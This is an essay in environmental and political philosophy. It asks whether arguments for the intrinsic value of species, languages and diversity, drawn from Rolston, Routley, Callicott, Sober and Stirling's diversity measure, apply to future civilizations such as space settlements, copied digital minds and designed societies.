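# Do the arguments for preserving species and cultures apply to future civilizations?

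## What intrinsic value and diversity mean

Many people think the disappearance of a species, a language or a culture is bad in itself, and not only because of how it affects those who remain. Philosophers examine this belief mainly in environmental ethics and political philosophy, and their arguments often use the ideas of diversity and intrinsic value, which is roughly the value a thing has in itself. If advanced AI lets people found many new societies, someone will have to decide whether it matters that those societies differ from one another. The arguments about species and cultures may or may not apply to that decision.

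Two real losses and an imaginary one show what is at issue. Cristina Calderón died in Chile in February 2022, aged 93. She had been the only remaining speaker of Yamana, the language of the Yagan community, since her sister died in 2003. Reuters' *A Chilean indigenous language vanishes as last native speaker dies* (2022) reports that she had compiled a dictionary of it with Spanish translations. George, a land snail about fourteen years old, died on New Year's Day 2019. He was the last known *Achatinella apexfulva*, a species once common in the mountains of O‘ahu. The Hawaii Department of Land and Natural Resources' *The Last Known Land Snail Of His Kind Dies* (2019) adds that a two-millimetre piece of his foot remains alive in a freezer in San Diego. In the imaginary case, two societies live very far apart, and one gradually adopts the other's language, laws and habits until no observer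 could tell them apart. Everybody agrees to the change, and nobody suffers from it.

Dying harmed George no more than it harmed the second-last snail of his species, but only George's death ended the species. If his death was worse than the earlier one, harm to the snail cannot be the reason. Calderón's death was a loss to her family and to Yagan people who might have learned from her. Whether it is a further loss that Yamana is no longer spoken is a separate question. In the imaginary case no one is harmed, so anything bad about it must be something other than harm to individuals.

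It is also not always obvious what has ended. Osage, a language of the American Plains, was counted as dead in 2005 after its last fluent speaker died, but revitalization has since produced about 40 proficient speakers, according to Native America Calling's *When is it OK to let a Native language die?* (2026). The Caddo Nation is attempting a similar revival after the death of its last fluent speaker, Edmond Johnson, which Liese reported in *'Keep going'* (2025). Whether a revived language restores the old one's value depends on what made the old one valuable.

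### Value in itself, as an end and as a means

*Intrinsic value* is value a thing has because of what it is, apart from its relations to anything else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) describes the philosopher G. E. Moore's way of looking for it, which is to imagine the thing existing entirely alone and judge whether its existence would be good. *Instrumental value* is value a thing has because it leads to something else of value, as when a plant yields a medicine. *Final value* is value a thing has as an end rather than a means, even if that value depends on relations such as its history.

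Philosophers traditionally treated intrinsic and final value as the same. *A Distinction in Value* (Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen, 1999) argues for separating them, and one of its examples is Napoleon's hat. Two black felt hats could be physically identical even if only one had belonged to Napoleon. Since the hats would not differ in themselves, they could not differ in intrinsic value. Many people would still take more trouble to save Napoleon's hat from a fire, for reasons other than its usefulness. If they are right to do so, the hat matters as an end because of its history, and so has final value that is not intrinsic.

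Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen grant that a wish to feel connected to a famous man may help explain why people come to value relics like the hat, but they deny that this makes the value instrumental. They compare such relics to a wilderness that no human has touched. Being untouched is a relation to humans, or rather the absence of one, and people can value the wilderness for it even if nobody could ever go there.

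Tucker raises a harder objection in *The Pen, the Dress, and the Coat*, arguing that a thing's final value cannot derive from the value of something else. But relics like Princess Diana's dress, the main example in the 1999 paper, matter only because their owners' lives mattered. Had Diana been a villain, her dress would have had a different value. Tucker concludes that such relics have sentimental value instead.

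The objection is strong against hats and dresses, but it less clearly applies to wilderness, whose value does not seem to come from the people who left it alone. Species and languages fall somewhere between the two. A language has a past, but its past is its own rather than a connection to a celebrity. Even if Tucker is right about relics, then, a species or a language may still matter as an end partly because of how it came to be.

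Authors use the word "intrinsic" differently. Morrow (2023), in *Towards a Consensus on the Intrinsic Value of Biodiversity*, uses it in a weak sense that covers every value that is not instrumental. This is probably the most charitable reading of "intrinsic value" in the UN's Convention on Biological Diversity. In the stricter vocabulary, most of these non-instrumental values are final values.

### What diversity is

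In *A General Framework for Analysing Diversity in Science, Technology and Society*, Stirling (2007) looked for what uses of the word "diversity" by ecologists, economists and energy planners have in common. He concluded that diversity is an attribute of any system whose elements fall into categories, and that it has three components. *Variety* is the number of categories, *balance* is how evenly the elements are spread across them, and *disparity* is how different the categories are from one another. Increasing any one component while holding the others fixed makes the system more diverse.

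Disparity is the easiest component to forget. Stirling points out that a community of twenty kinds of beetle is less diverse than one with fewer species that includes insects, reptiles and mammals. The invented collections below illustrate this. Each contains 100 animals, and the disparity scores run from 0 (no difference) to 1 (the greatest difference considered).

| | Collection A | Collection B |
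|---|---|---|
| Variety | 4 species | 3 species |
| Balance | 70, 10, 10 and 10 animals | 40, 30 and 30 animals |
| Disparity | Four beetles; 0.1 for every pair | Beetle and lizard 0.9; beetle and mouse 0.9; lizard and mouse 0.5 |
| Diversity (*D*) | 0.024 | 0.261 |

The bottom row comes from a formula that Stirling proposes for combining the components:

*D* = Σ *d*<sub>ij</sub> · *p*<sub>i</sub> · *p*<sub>j</sub>

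To calculate *D*, one multiplies the difference between each pair of species (*d*) by both species' shares of the collection (*p*), then adds up the results. In collection A, the three pairs that include the common beetle contribute 0.1 × 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.007 each, and the three pairs of rare beetles contribute 0.001 each, for a total of 0.024. In collection B, the pairs contribute 0.108, 0.108 and 0.045, for a total of 0.261. Equivalently, *D* is half the average difference between two animals drawn at random, if one returns the first before drawing the second.

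By this measure B is about eleven times as diverse as A, although A has more species. But the size of the gap depends on the disparity scores, which are judgements. An observer who scored every difference between species as 1 would get 0.24 for A and 0.33 for B, a much smaller gap, and one who only counted species would put A ahead. Stirling accepts this, and offers the formula as a tool for comparing viewpoints, not as a final measurement. Even counting requires deciding where one kind stops and another begins. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biodiversity Preservation* cites a review of 89 studies in which switching from one definition of "species" to another raised the number of species by nearly half.

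Whichever of these choices we make, a collection with only one kind in it has a diversity of zero. A *monoculture*, meaning a world filled with copies or near copies of one kind of life or society, therefore scores at or near zero, whether it has a thousand members or a trillion.

### The value of a kind and the value of variety

Measuring diversity does not show that it is good. Stirling's reasons for wanting it are mostly instrumental: a mixed system copes better with surprises and encourages innovation, though it is often less efficient. If diversity has final value, it matters even without such benefits. In *On the Intrinsic Value of Diversity*, Baum and Owe (2024) trace one line of thought back to Aquinas, who held that an angel is better than a stone but that two angels are not thereby better than an angel and a stone. On this view, the value of a collection is not just the sum of the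 values of its members.

We therefore need to distinguish the *value of a kind* from the *value of variety*. The first is the value of one particular species, language, culture or civilization. The second is the value of there being many different kinds, and it belongs to the whole collection rather than to any single member. Morrow warns against confusing the two, and notes that a place can lose variety without any extinction. Suppose that collection B lives on an island, and that its 30 mice die out and are replaced by 30 more beetles. The island's diversity drops from 0.261 to 0.189, but if the same species of mouse thrives on the mainland, no species has gone extinct.

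A species can also disappear without any loss of diversity. Suppose the island's mice are the last of their species, and 30 voles replace them that differ from the beetles and lizards exactly as much as the mice did. The island's diversity is still 0.261, but the mouse species is extinct. Anyone who thinks this is bad must be thinking of the mice or their species, not of variety.

The two values also differ in type. Diversity could have intrinsic value in the strict sense because it consists of relations among the parts of a collection, and Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen count such relations as internal to the whole. Baum and Owe similarly treat a frog and a human together as a single "group object", which has diversity much as a person has height. A species or language that matters because of its past, however, can have only final value.

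### Better for someone, or simply better

A separate disagreement is about whether a good outcome has to benefit someone. On a *person-affecting view*, one outcome can be better than another only if it is better for someone. Those who reject this view believe in *impersonal value*, which an outcome can have without being better for anyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia's article on intrinsic value gives an example of how something can be good for someone without clearly being good. Health is good for John, but if John is a villain, one may doubt whether his being healthy is a good thing.

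People who hold a person-affecting view can still regret many extinctions because of how they affect people. Hundreds of schoolchildren had seen George, and Yagan families may wish they could speak as their grandparents did. But the view rules out regret that goes beyond such interests. Baum and Owe discuss Levy's thought experiment of an "assimilation machine", which painlessly turns willing members of a minority culture into members of the majority and may even benefit them. Levy finds that the loss of the culture still seems bad, and Baum and Owe agree, but on a person-affecting view there is nothing to object to if nobody is worse off.

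It is hard to say how much weight the intuition deserves. Real assimilation has often involved force, and people who imagine the machine may be reacting to that history even when the description rules out force. The two distant societies are a somewhat better test because they don't remind readers of any particular episode, but for the same reason many readers may have no firm intuition about them.

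Final value and impersonal value are different. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen observe that one might think Diana's dress worth preserving without thinking the world better for containing it. Perhaps it would only be bad if such a thing ceased to exist, or if somebody wilfully destroyed it. If so, its value gives people a reason to protect it once it exists, but no reason to create more things like it.

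### Three model civilizations and a test

A *future civilization* is a lasting society of humans, digital minds or both that develops after AI can do most of what people do. A *digital mind* is a mind that runs on a computer and that someone could in principle copy exactly. Three invented cases cover much of the range of future civilizations.

- **The settlement.** Several thousand people leave Earth. Centuries later their descendants speak a language that grew out of their ancestors' languages, and keep laws and festivals whose origins they can trace.
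- **The copied population.** An operator takes one digital mind and runs a million copies of it. The copies begin alike, and live in much the same way, though they may drift apart with time.
- **The designed society.** Planners settle the language, customs, institutions and temperaments of a society before its first member exists. They can make it as unlike other societies as they please, but on its first day it has no past.

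We can use a *transfer test* to find out whether an argument about species or cultures extends to any of these. We identify the property that gives the original thing its value, then check whether the new thing has that property. The result depends on which property we identify, as Napoleon's hat shows. If the hat is valuable because it is warm, a good replica is just as valuable. If it is valuable because Napoleon wore it, even an exact replica lacks that value. If it is valuable because it adds a new kind of hat to a museum's collection, a replica can do the same for a museum that has nothing like it, but adds little to one that already has the original.

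The reasons for preserving species and cultures fall into three groups, and the test is different for each. Reasons from *history* depend on how a particular thing came about, so the test is whether the society has a past of the relevant sort. The settlement clearly has its own past, while the copies share the past of the mind they came from. Reasons from *variety* depend on what a thing adds to the range of kinds, so the test is how the new society compares with the others. Reasons from *members' interests* depend on what a way of life does for those who live it, so they apply only if the society has members who can fare well or badly, which is disputed for digital minds.

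Some reasons for preservation can apply to a new society even when others don't. The designed society has no history when it starts, but it may be the only one of its kind, and its members may come to care a great deal whether it lasts.

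## Why a species might matter in itself

Elliot's *Why Preserve Species?* (1980) asks whether preserving a species has any value beyond its effects on the individuals that belong to it. The death of George the snail raised the same question. If the answer is yes, the species itself matters, in addition to its members and the people who are sorry to lose it.

Ecologists often assume that species have intrinsic value. In *Intrinsic value as a topic of argument, not a premise of policy*, Newman discusses a statement declaring that ecosystems have intrinsic value, and points out that ecologists who use this language rarely defend it at length. Philosophers have been trying to defend the intrinsic value of species since the 1970s.

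Some philosophers think species matter in themselves, partly because arguments from usefulness leave many species out. In one such argument, species are like the rivets in an aeroplane, which can lose a few safely but will crash if people keep removing them. In another, they are like the pages of an unread book about the natural world. Rolston (1995), in *Duties to Endangered Species*, accepts that these are moral reasons, since people need working ecosystems and benefit from knowledge. But he doubts that they give people much reason to protect the tidal shore beggar's-tick, an increasingly rare plant that looks very like its relatives, which are common weeds. It probably supports no ecosystem and will probably never be useful to anyone. The same is true of many endangered species, because a species with few members usually has little effect on its surroundings. The Stanford Encyclopedia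 of Philosophy compares protecting species only for their usefulness to protecting citizens' health only to raise national income, which would give a government little reason to look after people who are too old to work.

### Rolston's argument from lineages

Holmes Rolston, an American environmental philosopher, first proposed a different kind of reason in a 1985 article, *Duties to endangered species*. His argument has roughly these premises:

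1. A species is a real historical thing, a line of ancestors and descendants, and not just a label for similar organisms.
2. The line maintains itself. Each generation passes on a form of life, which changes with its surroundings and lasts far longer than any one organism.
3. What is good for the line can differ from what is good for the organisms in it.
4. These forms of life are, on the whole, good.
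5. Extinction ends a form of life and everything that might have developed from it. An ordinary death does neither.

Rolston concludes that people have a duty to a species itself not to drive it extinct. The duty is *prima facie*, which means stronger reasons can override it.

Rolston needs his first premise, that species are real, because nobody can owe anything to a label. Taxonomists do revise their labels. When ornithologists decided that the Mexican duck was a kind of mallard, it came off the US endangered list, according to Hettinger's teaching notes, *Rolston, Duties to Endangered Species (1985)*. Rolston replies that species are like mountains, because people can disagree about where one mountain stops and the next starts without doubting that there are mountains. He does not extend this to genera or families, because organisms don't reproduce at those levels.

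Rolston supports the third premise with several examples from ecology. Forest fires kill individual aspens, but the species would die out without fires, which restart the growth of the forest. Predators kill individual elk but keep the species fit. Many organisms carry genes that make them slightly less healthy or fertile, yet these genes add to the variation that lets a species adapt.

Chapman's rhododendron, an endangered shrub of the American Southeast, illustrates the fifth premise. Another plant grows nearby after one dies, but the death of the last plant ends a history of millions of years, and nothing further can come of it. Rolston calls this "superkilling" because it kills the species as well as the individual.

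Rolston values the continuing process of evolution more than the organisms it produces, so he denies that zoos can preserve a species. In his view, they only keep a collection of animals away from the natural selection that shaped them. This seems too strong, since conservationists once took every remaining California condor into captivity, and that is why condors live in the wild today.

Rolston also puts species ahead of individual animals. He cites a case in which people killed hundreds of rabbits on an island to protect a plant once thought extinct. Hettinger observes in his notes that examples like this show that officials act as if species count, but not that they are right to do so.

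### Can a lineage have interests?

The third premise is the most doubtful. Fires are good for aspens in the sense that they lead to more aspens later. Whether they are also good for the species, as something distinct from those later trees, depends on whether a species can do well or badly. Rolston admits that a species does not care about anything and that nobody can directly help or hurt it. Yet he later writes that endangered species "have their own welfare".

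Something can tend to last without having an interest in lasting. A river can keep its course for thousands of years while all the water in it changes, but it is no better off for continuing. Rolston describes reproduction as a species defending itself, but most biologists explain it by its advantages to organisms and their genes, and treat the survival of the species as a by-product. Biology therefore doesn't settle the matter in his favour. Heyd (2010), in *Cultural diversity and biodiversity*, denies that species have an interest in continuing, though he allows that cultures might.

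Having biological interests may not be enough to make something matter in itself. A tapeworm can flourish, but the Stanford Encyclopedia notes that sceptics see no reason to give its flourishing any moral weight.

However, much of Rolston's argument still holds if he drops the claim about interests. Napoleon's hat has no welfare, but it may still matter as an end because of its past. A species could matter in the same way, because it has a long history that extinction ends permanently. People would then have duties *concerning* the species rather than duties *to* it. *The Last Man* (Lamb 2018) quotes the philosopher H. J. McCloskey's example of a great painting, which even the last person in the universe might have a duty to preserve, though it would not be a duty to the painting.

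Rolston recognizes that his argument risks the *genetic fallacy*, which is to infer that a thing is valuable now merely from how it began. He answers that one cannot sharply separate a species from the process that produced it. That may be true, but it does not show that the species is good. He needs his fourth premise to show that, and smallpox is the obvious difficulty for that premise.

### Smallpox

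Smallpox killed hundreds of millions of people in the twentieth century. The last natural case was in 1977, and the only known samples of the virus are in two laboratories, one in Atlanta and one in Russia. Bioethics Today's *Deliberating Over Ending Two Species* describes a debate at the World Health Organization about whether to destroy them. The virus is an old lineage that nobody designed, and its extinction would be permanent. If this is enough to make a species valuable, eradicating smallpox involved a moral loss.

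Rolston says that people can override the duty to a species if it is a pest or a disease organism. On this view, eradicating smallpox was right, but there was still some reason to keep the virus, much as there is some reason to keep a leg that a surgeon has to amputate. Some people do feel this way. IEET's opinion piece *The Smallpox Dilemma* asks how people who hope to be morally mature could knowingly end a whole species. But the public argument over the remaining samples has mostly been about research and the danger of an escape, with little sign of regret for the virus.

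The samples are in one way a better test than eradication was, because a virus in a secure freezer is not killing anyone. If the lineage matters in itself, we have a reason to keep them. But Rolston's own theory may not support this. A frozen virus, like a caged animal, is not part of an evolving population, so he could say that the superkilling was over by 1977 and that destroying the samples would add little to it.

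One could also deny that smallpox ever had this kind of value. Rolston leaves room for this, since he says only that forms of life are good "on the whole" and that duties to them vary with their level of development. But then being a lineage is not enough to make a species valuable. It must also be complex, beautiful or good in some other way, and a defender of species has to say which, and then check that the beggar's-tick qualifies. If the requirement is that a species be harmless to people, the argument depends on human interests, which it was supposed to avoid.

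Mosquitoes help separate these possibilities. Bioethics Today reports that scientists introduced a mutation that makes female mosquitoes infertile, and that it spread to 75 per cent of a population. Malaria, which some mosquitoes carry, kills more than half a million people a year, so the case for using such a method is strong. Both the mosquito and the virus are lineages, so someone who hesitates to wipe out the mosquito but not the virus is probably responding to the animal's complexity or its place in nature.

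### The last man

In *Is There a Need for a New, an Environmental, Ethic?* (1973), Richard Routley, who later took the name Sylvan, gave the best-known argument that nature matters apart from people. He attacked the principle that people may do as they wish provided that they do not harm others or irreparably harm themselves. He imagined the last person on Earth killing every animal and plant within reach, painlessly if need be. The principle permits this, because the man harms no other person and nobody will come after him to miss what he destroys. Routley thought the killing clearly wrong, so he rejected the principle. His argument does not mention lineages.

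In a second version, there are many last people, and they know that radiation has left them infertile. They kill all the wild animals, empty the seas of fish and replace the forests with quarries and plantations, perhaps just to keep everybody in work. Routley thought that they also act badly, even though their reasons are ordinary. His examples also include a real case, the hunting of the blue whale, and he tentatively suggested amending the principle to rule out "speciecide".

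Lamb argues that the last man example refutes the principle but doesn't establish what should replace it. Routley's paper does not commit him to the view that living things have intrinsic value. He considered an alternative, that an act may be wrong if it would harm people were they there. Lamb also finds a forerunner in G. E. Moore, who in 1903 compared a beautiful world with a heap of filth, neither of which anyone would ever see, and judged it better that the beautiful one should exist. By 1912 Moore believed that nothing is good in itself unless it contains some feeling. First reactions to such cases may not be very reliable if Moore could abandon his own.

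The story is also weak evidence that species in particular matter, because the last man kills a vast number of sentient animals and ruins many beautiful places, and either could explain why his conduct seems wrong. To isolate the value of a species, suppose instead that he is going to fell one of two trees. They are the same age, equally beautiful, and would leave the same number of seedlings, but one is the last of its species and the other belongs to a common one. Anyone who thinks it worse to fell the first tree seems to care about the species. This reaction is likely to be much weaker than the reaction to Routley's original case.

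Some philosophers think that the last man shows bad character but destroys nothing of value. Attfield (2008), in *The Ethics of the Environment*, attributes this view to John Passmore and Thomas Hill, and reports the usual reply that something must make it wrong to behave like a vandal. Rolston similarly replies that nobody needs a prohibition on destroying worthless things.

This argument works better against a simple appeal to vandalism than against Hill's *Ideals of Human Excellence and Preserving Natural Environments* (1983). Hill suggests that people who see nature only as a resource probably lack traits they need in dealing with other people. To become humble, a person has to learn that things can matter apart from their effects on him, and children seem to learn this from stray dogs and favourite trees as well as from people. People who enjoy a thing also usually come to want it to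 survive for its own sake, as they do with mementos, and a person without this tendency may not be very grateful to other people either. None of this requires the tree to have value, just as a man who likes smashing dolls may have something wrong with him even if the dolls are worthless.

But Hill says these connections are psychological and accepts that there may be exceptions. If the last man is an exception who was humble and grateful towards everyone he knew, Hill has little to say against him. The last people are also a problem for Hill's view, because they may simply be afraid of unemployment. Altshuler considers a wider family of theories that, like Hill's, use features of human beings to explain the limits on how people may treat nature.

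A variation on the case may help to separate the two explanations. Suppose one last man burns down a real forest, and another burns down a plastic one that he believes is real. Their characters are equally bad, so anyone who still thinks the first man did something worse must think a real forest has a value that the plastic one lacks. One can accept both explanations and say that the first man is no more wicked than the second, but that he destroyed something more valuable.

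### Value that comes from valuers

If a forest or a species does have such value, where does it come from? *Intrinsic Value in Nature* (Callicott, 1995) begins with Edwin Pister, a biologist at the California fisheries department who fought to save the Devil's Hole pupfish, a thumb-sized desert fish. Farms were pumping out the groundwater it depended on. Pister and his allies took the case to the US Supreme Court and won. His colleagues kept asking what good the fish was. For years he tried to think of uses for it, such as possibly helping doctors treat kidney disease, because its kidneys can cope with water much saltier than the sea. Eventually he began to answer, "What good are you?"

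The retort reminds people that they think they matter even when they are no use to anybody. It does not prove that a fish matters in the same way, but Callicott has another argument for that. He holds that things have value only because someone values them, but that people can value anything for its own sake, and not only as a means, if they have good reasons. They can therefore value a species for its own sake, even though a species cannot value itself.

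Rolston avoids the problem about interests by tracing value to organisms that strive to stay alive, including plants, which strive without being conscious. Callicott finds this persuasive for a single plant, but objects that conservationists care mostly about species and ecosystems, which do not strive, so Rolston has to introduce other types of value for them.

Callicott's "intrinsic value" is final value in the stricter vocabulary, since it depends on a relation to valuers. The valuers are human, but no human has to benefit. For example, someone can want the pupfish to survive long after her own death, in a pool that nobody visits.

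Recognizing that a species has value in itself would shift the burden of proof. Callicott borrows this point from Warwick Fox, who argues that if nature is only useful, those who object to destroying part of it must show that people would do better to leave it alone. If nature matters for its own sake, whoever wants to destroy part of it must justify doing so. Destroying a species could still be justified, just as killing people can be in war.

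One worry is that if species are valuable only because people value them, their value could disappear when people lose interest. Callicott agrees that nothing would be valuable without valuers. He can still condemn a last man who cares about nothing, because the people imagining the case care about forests and can judge it by their own values. Green (1996), in *Two Distinctions in Environmental Goodness*, also objects that if value comes from valuers, endangered species resemble fur coats and paintings, which are ends only because people treat them as ends. Green thinks environmentalists wanted something more objective.

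Callicott says that people give one another good reasons for valuing a species through moral argument, as the abolitionists did when they argued against slavery. But anyone giving a reason to value the pupfish has to point to something about it, such as its age or uniqueness. This raises the question of whether the pupfish would have been worth saving even if nobody had noticed that feature. Callicott's theory explains how a species could have final value, but not which species do.

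Green thinks most value in nature is objective but depends on circumstances. Cape Barren geese were so rare in the 1970s that every breeding pair was precious, and twenty years later they were sometimes a nuisance. The cane toad does great damage in Australia, but would be very valuable in a place where it was the only predator of a destructive beetle. These examples don't quite show that the value of a species varies. A pair of geese mattered more in the 1970s because the survival of the species depended on it, but the species may have had the same value throughout. The toad's harm to other species may outweigh whatever value its own species has.

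### Evolution as an achievement

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin discussed the idea that the creative work that seems to have gone into a species might give people a reason to value it. According to Heyd, Dworkin suggested in 1993 that people find it a "cosmic shame" when human beings wipe out a species, even one without beauty or scientific interest. On this view, evolution produces a species somewhat as an artist produces a painting, so destroying the species wastes nature's investment in it. Heyd notes that Dworkin recommends taking this view seriously but does not commit himself to it.

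Heyd replies that an achievement is the result of intentional effort, and that to respect it is to respect the person who made the effort. Evolution involves no intention, so he does not count species as achievements. People may feel awe at how long evolution took, but Heyd thinks that awe and respect have different implications for what we should do. He also finds the sense of shame suspiciously selective, since it does not extend to domesticated species, rats or bacteria.

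A religious believer can answer that God is the achiever. Rolston points out that many people see species this way, and he calls Noah's ark the first endangered species project. Believers would still have to decide whether this view also gives them a reason to preserve smallpox.

People who don't believe in a creator could value a species for its history without calling it an achievement. Many people would object if somebody filled in the Grand Canyon, even though nobody carved it, and their objection need not be only about tourism. A species is also the outcome of a long process that nobody directed and nobody can repeat. Calling that process an "investment" doesn't strengthen the argument, because having spent a lot on a project is no reason to keep the result unless the result is worth having. So either the species is good on other grounds, or its history gives it final value directly.

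### The species that nobody mourns

If history gives species value, the past contains an enormous number of losses. Heyd cites an estimate that 99.9 per cent of all species that ever existed are extinct. He asks why we should worry about the panda if we do not regret the extinction of the dinosaurs.

The absence of grief is weak evidence that a loss was not bad. Hardly anyone mourns a particular stranger who died in the twelfth century, but that death may have been very bad. People also have a special reason for not regretting the dinosaurs' extinction, since without it people would probably not exist. Heyd's question is harder when people could prevent the extinction. Suppose a species is dying out today from natural causes. Rolston says that nobody has a duty to the species to save it, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that each lineage matters in itself.

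He attributes the difference to human responsibility, comparing natural extinction to death from natural causes and human-caused extinction to murder. But death from natural causes is usually bad too, and doctors try to prevent it. The comparison explains why causing an extinction is worse than allowing one, but it gives no reason to think that a natural extinction is not a loss.

Rolston also claims that natural and human-caused extinctions differ biologically. In natural extinction other species take over, while humans "only dead-end" a lineage. This contrast is too simple, because the asteroid that killed off most of the dinosaurs also ended many lineages without descendants, and Rolston himself says that diversity recovered after such catastrophes. Elliott Sober, among other critics, doubts that the distinction between natural and artificial matters so much morally.

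Defenders of species also appeal to the rate of loss. Rolston reports that the United States had lost at least 500 species, subspecies and varieties since 1600, when about ten would have been lost at the natural rate, and that 41 of Hawaii's 68 unique bird species were extinct or nearly so. Callicott cites E. O. Wilson's 1988 estimate that species were going extinct at about a thousand times the natural rate. Some forecasts from that period were more speculative. Hettinger asks in notes whether the loss of up to a fifth of all species, predicted in 1980, ever happened. Still, extinction is clearly much faster than it would be without people.

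Heyd wonders why the speed of extinction should matter morally. If every species has value, a faster rate is worse simply because more species are lost. Speed could also matter because new species cannot form quickly enough to replace the old ones. But this second reason concerns the value of variety rather than the value of a particular species, since a new species of bear would not console someone who cares about the panda for its own sake.

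### What the arguments rely on

These arguments repeatedly appeal to a few properties of species. None of the properties is as simple as it first appears.

- **Long history.** Rolston's lineages and Dworkin's investment both depend on it. Yet all living species probably descend from the same early forms of life, so in one sense their histories are equally long. They differ in how long they have been separate. The tuatara, a reptile from New Zealand, parted from its closest living relatives about 250 million years ago, while many other species have been separate for less than a million.
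- **Independence of human design.** This would explain why people who feel shame at the loss of a wild species may feel none over a domesticated one. It cannot be essential for anyone who would regret the loss of an ancient breed of cattle, which owes much of its character to farmers.
- **Irreplaceability.** Rolston stresses that extinction is permanent, but permanence alone proves little, because every individual mouse is irreplaceable too, and so is the smallpox virus. It is also unclear what would count as a replacement. If scientists one day grew living snails from the frozen piece of George's foot, the snails would have his genes, but they would come from a laboratory after a gap in which no snail of the species was alive. Whether they would bring back what was lost depends on whether the value was in the form of life or in its unbroken descent.

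## Whether the variety of species has value of its own

Someone could reject every argument for the value of a single species and still think a world with many species better than a world with few. Conservation biologists have often taken the value of variety for granted. In 1985 the biologist Michael Soulé included "diversity of organisms is good" among the value judgements on which he thought their new field rested. Wienhues, Baard and colleagues (2023) note in *The ethics of species extinctions* that he did not argue for it in detail. He thought that nobody could test or prove such a statement, and pointed out that people generally enjoy variety, which may be why zoos and national parks are so popular. But if variety were good only because people enjoy it, its value would be only instrumental.

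Seven years later, governments put a similar claim into the Convention on Biological Diversity. Its preamble begins with "the intrinsic value of biological diversity", followed by its ecological, economic, scientific, aesthetic and other values. Baum and Owe note that every UN member state except the United States has ratified it. But the governments did not agree on how much this intrinsic value should count, and in the same preamble they accept that development and the eradication of poverty are the "first and overriding priorities" of developing countries.

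Soulé also held that "biotic diversity has intrinsic value", but he explained this by saying that species have value in themselves, perhaps because of their long evolutionary heritage. That is close to Rolston's argument, and it would still apply if only one species were left. An argument for the value of variety has to show that a species matters partly because it differs from other species.

### A property of a collection

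Morrow argues that biodiversity is a property, comparable to the age structure of a town, and not a very large object such as all the plants and animals taken together. People can have duties to the residents of a town, and perhaps to the town, but hardly to its age structure. So if only things with interests can have intrinsic value, biodiversity has none. Morrow replies that people value some properties, such as beauty, as ends without supposing that they owe beauty anything.

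The amount of variety also depends on whether one counts the species in each place or in all places together. Suppose two valleys each have ten plant species, with none in common. Then a few hardy plants spread to both and many of the originals die out, leaving the same twelve species in each valley. Each valley has gained two species, but the total has fallen from twenty to twelve. Soulé noticed something similar in cities such as Sydney, Athens and Mexico City, where gardens contain many kinds of plants, but largely the same kinds in each city.

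Ecologists who have grown different numbers of species in small plots have generally found that plots with more species do better by measures such as the amount of plant matter. But Morrow points out in *A Scale Problem with the Ecosystem Services Argument for Protecting Biodiversity* that these results concern variety within an ecosystem, while extinction reduces the variety of the whole world. Two large reviews found that the number of species at individual sites had not fallen on average, even though the global number had. Other ecologists doubt that the sites were representative. If the reviews are roughly right, an ecosystem can keep working well while the world loses species, so anyone who wants to keep the global number high may have to value variety for its own sake, rather than for its usefulness.

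Morrow offers two main reasons for valuing biodiversity for its own sake. First, it is complex, beautiful, interesting and hard to restore, and people often value things for these qualities. Second, many people sincerely believe that it has intrinsic value. Morrow argues that this belief, though it doesn't prove the claim, shifts the burden of proof unless the belief is harmful or objectionable. Public decisions already take account of many disputed values, such as what an animal symbolizes to a nation, so it would be unfair to exclude this one without a strong reason. Morrow adds that neglecting something valuable is a moral error, whereas protecting something worthless may only waste money.

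The last point is doubtful, since a government could have spent the money on saving lives. The point about fairness is stronger, but it is a reason to respect people's beliefs about variety whether or not they are true.

Donald Maier, a critic of biodiversity's value whom Morrow discusses, argues that people who grow up with fewer species will adjust their values and not miss the others. Morrow answers that they would adjust equally well to a world rich in species, so Maier's argument gives no reason to prefer either world.

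### One species among ten million

Elliott Sober raised a different problem in *Philosophical Problems for Environmentalism* (1986). If variety is what matters, losing one species among very many is a very small loss. Yet some environmentalists regard any extinction as serious, so the value of variety cannot explain their concern.

The size of the loss depends on how one measures variety. The table compares three imaginary losses, first by counting species and then by Stirling's formula for diversity, *D*. In each case, all the species are equally common and equally different from one another.

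| Loss | Fall in number of species | Fall in *D* |
|---|---|---|
| 10 species become 9 | 10% | 1.2% |
| 10,000,000 become 9,999,999 | 0.00001% | 0.000000000001% |
| 10,000,000 become 1,000 | 99.99% | 0.1% |

By either measure, losing one of ten million species is trivial, as Sober's argument requires. The bottom row is more surprising. With a thousand equally common species, two animals drawn at random will almost always belong to different species, so adding millions more hardly raises *D*. Anyone who thinks a mass extinction would be a terrible loss of variety therefore needs a measure that keeps rising with the number of species.

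Some pairs of species differ more than others. Baum and Owe think it better, other things being equal, to preserve a rodent and a frog than a rodent and a marsupial, because rodents and marsupials are both mammals. One could measure variety by adding up how long each species has been separate from its closest living relatives. The tuatara would then contribute about 250 times as much as a species that split off a million years ago.

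*In defence of biodiversity* discusses the philosopher Carlos Santana's objection that if all species have equal intrinsic value, that value cannot help conservationists decide which to save. Valuing variety helps to answer this objection. Some species contribute more to variety than others, which gives conservationists a reason to save the tuatara first. But the tuatara contributes only a small part of the total variety, and Sober's argument still applies to it.

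Baum and Owe reply that Sober's argument shows only that environmentalists who mourn every extinction must value something besides variety, such as species themselves. They make the same reply to Levy, who applied the argument to cultures. Their reply seems right, because conservationists can hold several values at once, a position that *Value pluralism supports portfolio approaches in conservation* defends. Someone might grieve for George the snail because his species had a long history of its own, and fear a mass extinction because it would leave the world much less varied.

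Sober also infers rather quickly that a small share of the value is a small amount. If the variety of life is enormously valuable, a ten-millionth of its value might still be worth some trouble to save. And people rarely choose whether to lose exactly one species. If all ten million species contribute equally, a policy that wipes out a million of them destroys a tenth of the total value, even though each extinction destroys only a ten-millionth.

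Environmentalists sometimes worry that if each species matters only a little, people will ignore one extinction after another until very few species remain. In a passage quoted on Karkathar's course page, *The Value of Biodiversity*, Sober replies that we cannot tell from a slippery slope argument how close we are to disaster. He adds that if each remaining species grows more important as others disappear, the reduction in diversity should be enough to justify preservation without such an argument. A defender of variety can accept this, because the danger of ignoring small losses does not make any one of them large, though it is a reason to judge policies by their combined effects.

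### Unknown uses and works of art

Sober also criticizes the argument that people should save an obscure species because it may turn out to be useful. He thinks that not knowing whether a species will be useful is no reason to save it, and remarks, "Out of nothing, nothing comes." A small chance of a great loss is not always decisive either. People board aeroplanes despite the risk of a crash because the flight will very probably bring them a modest benefit.

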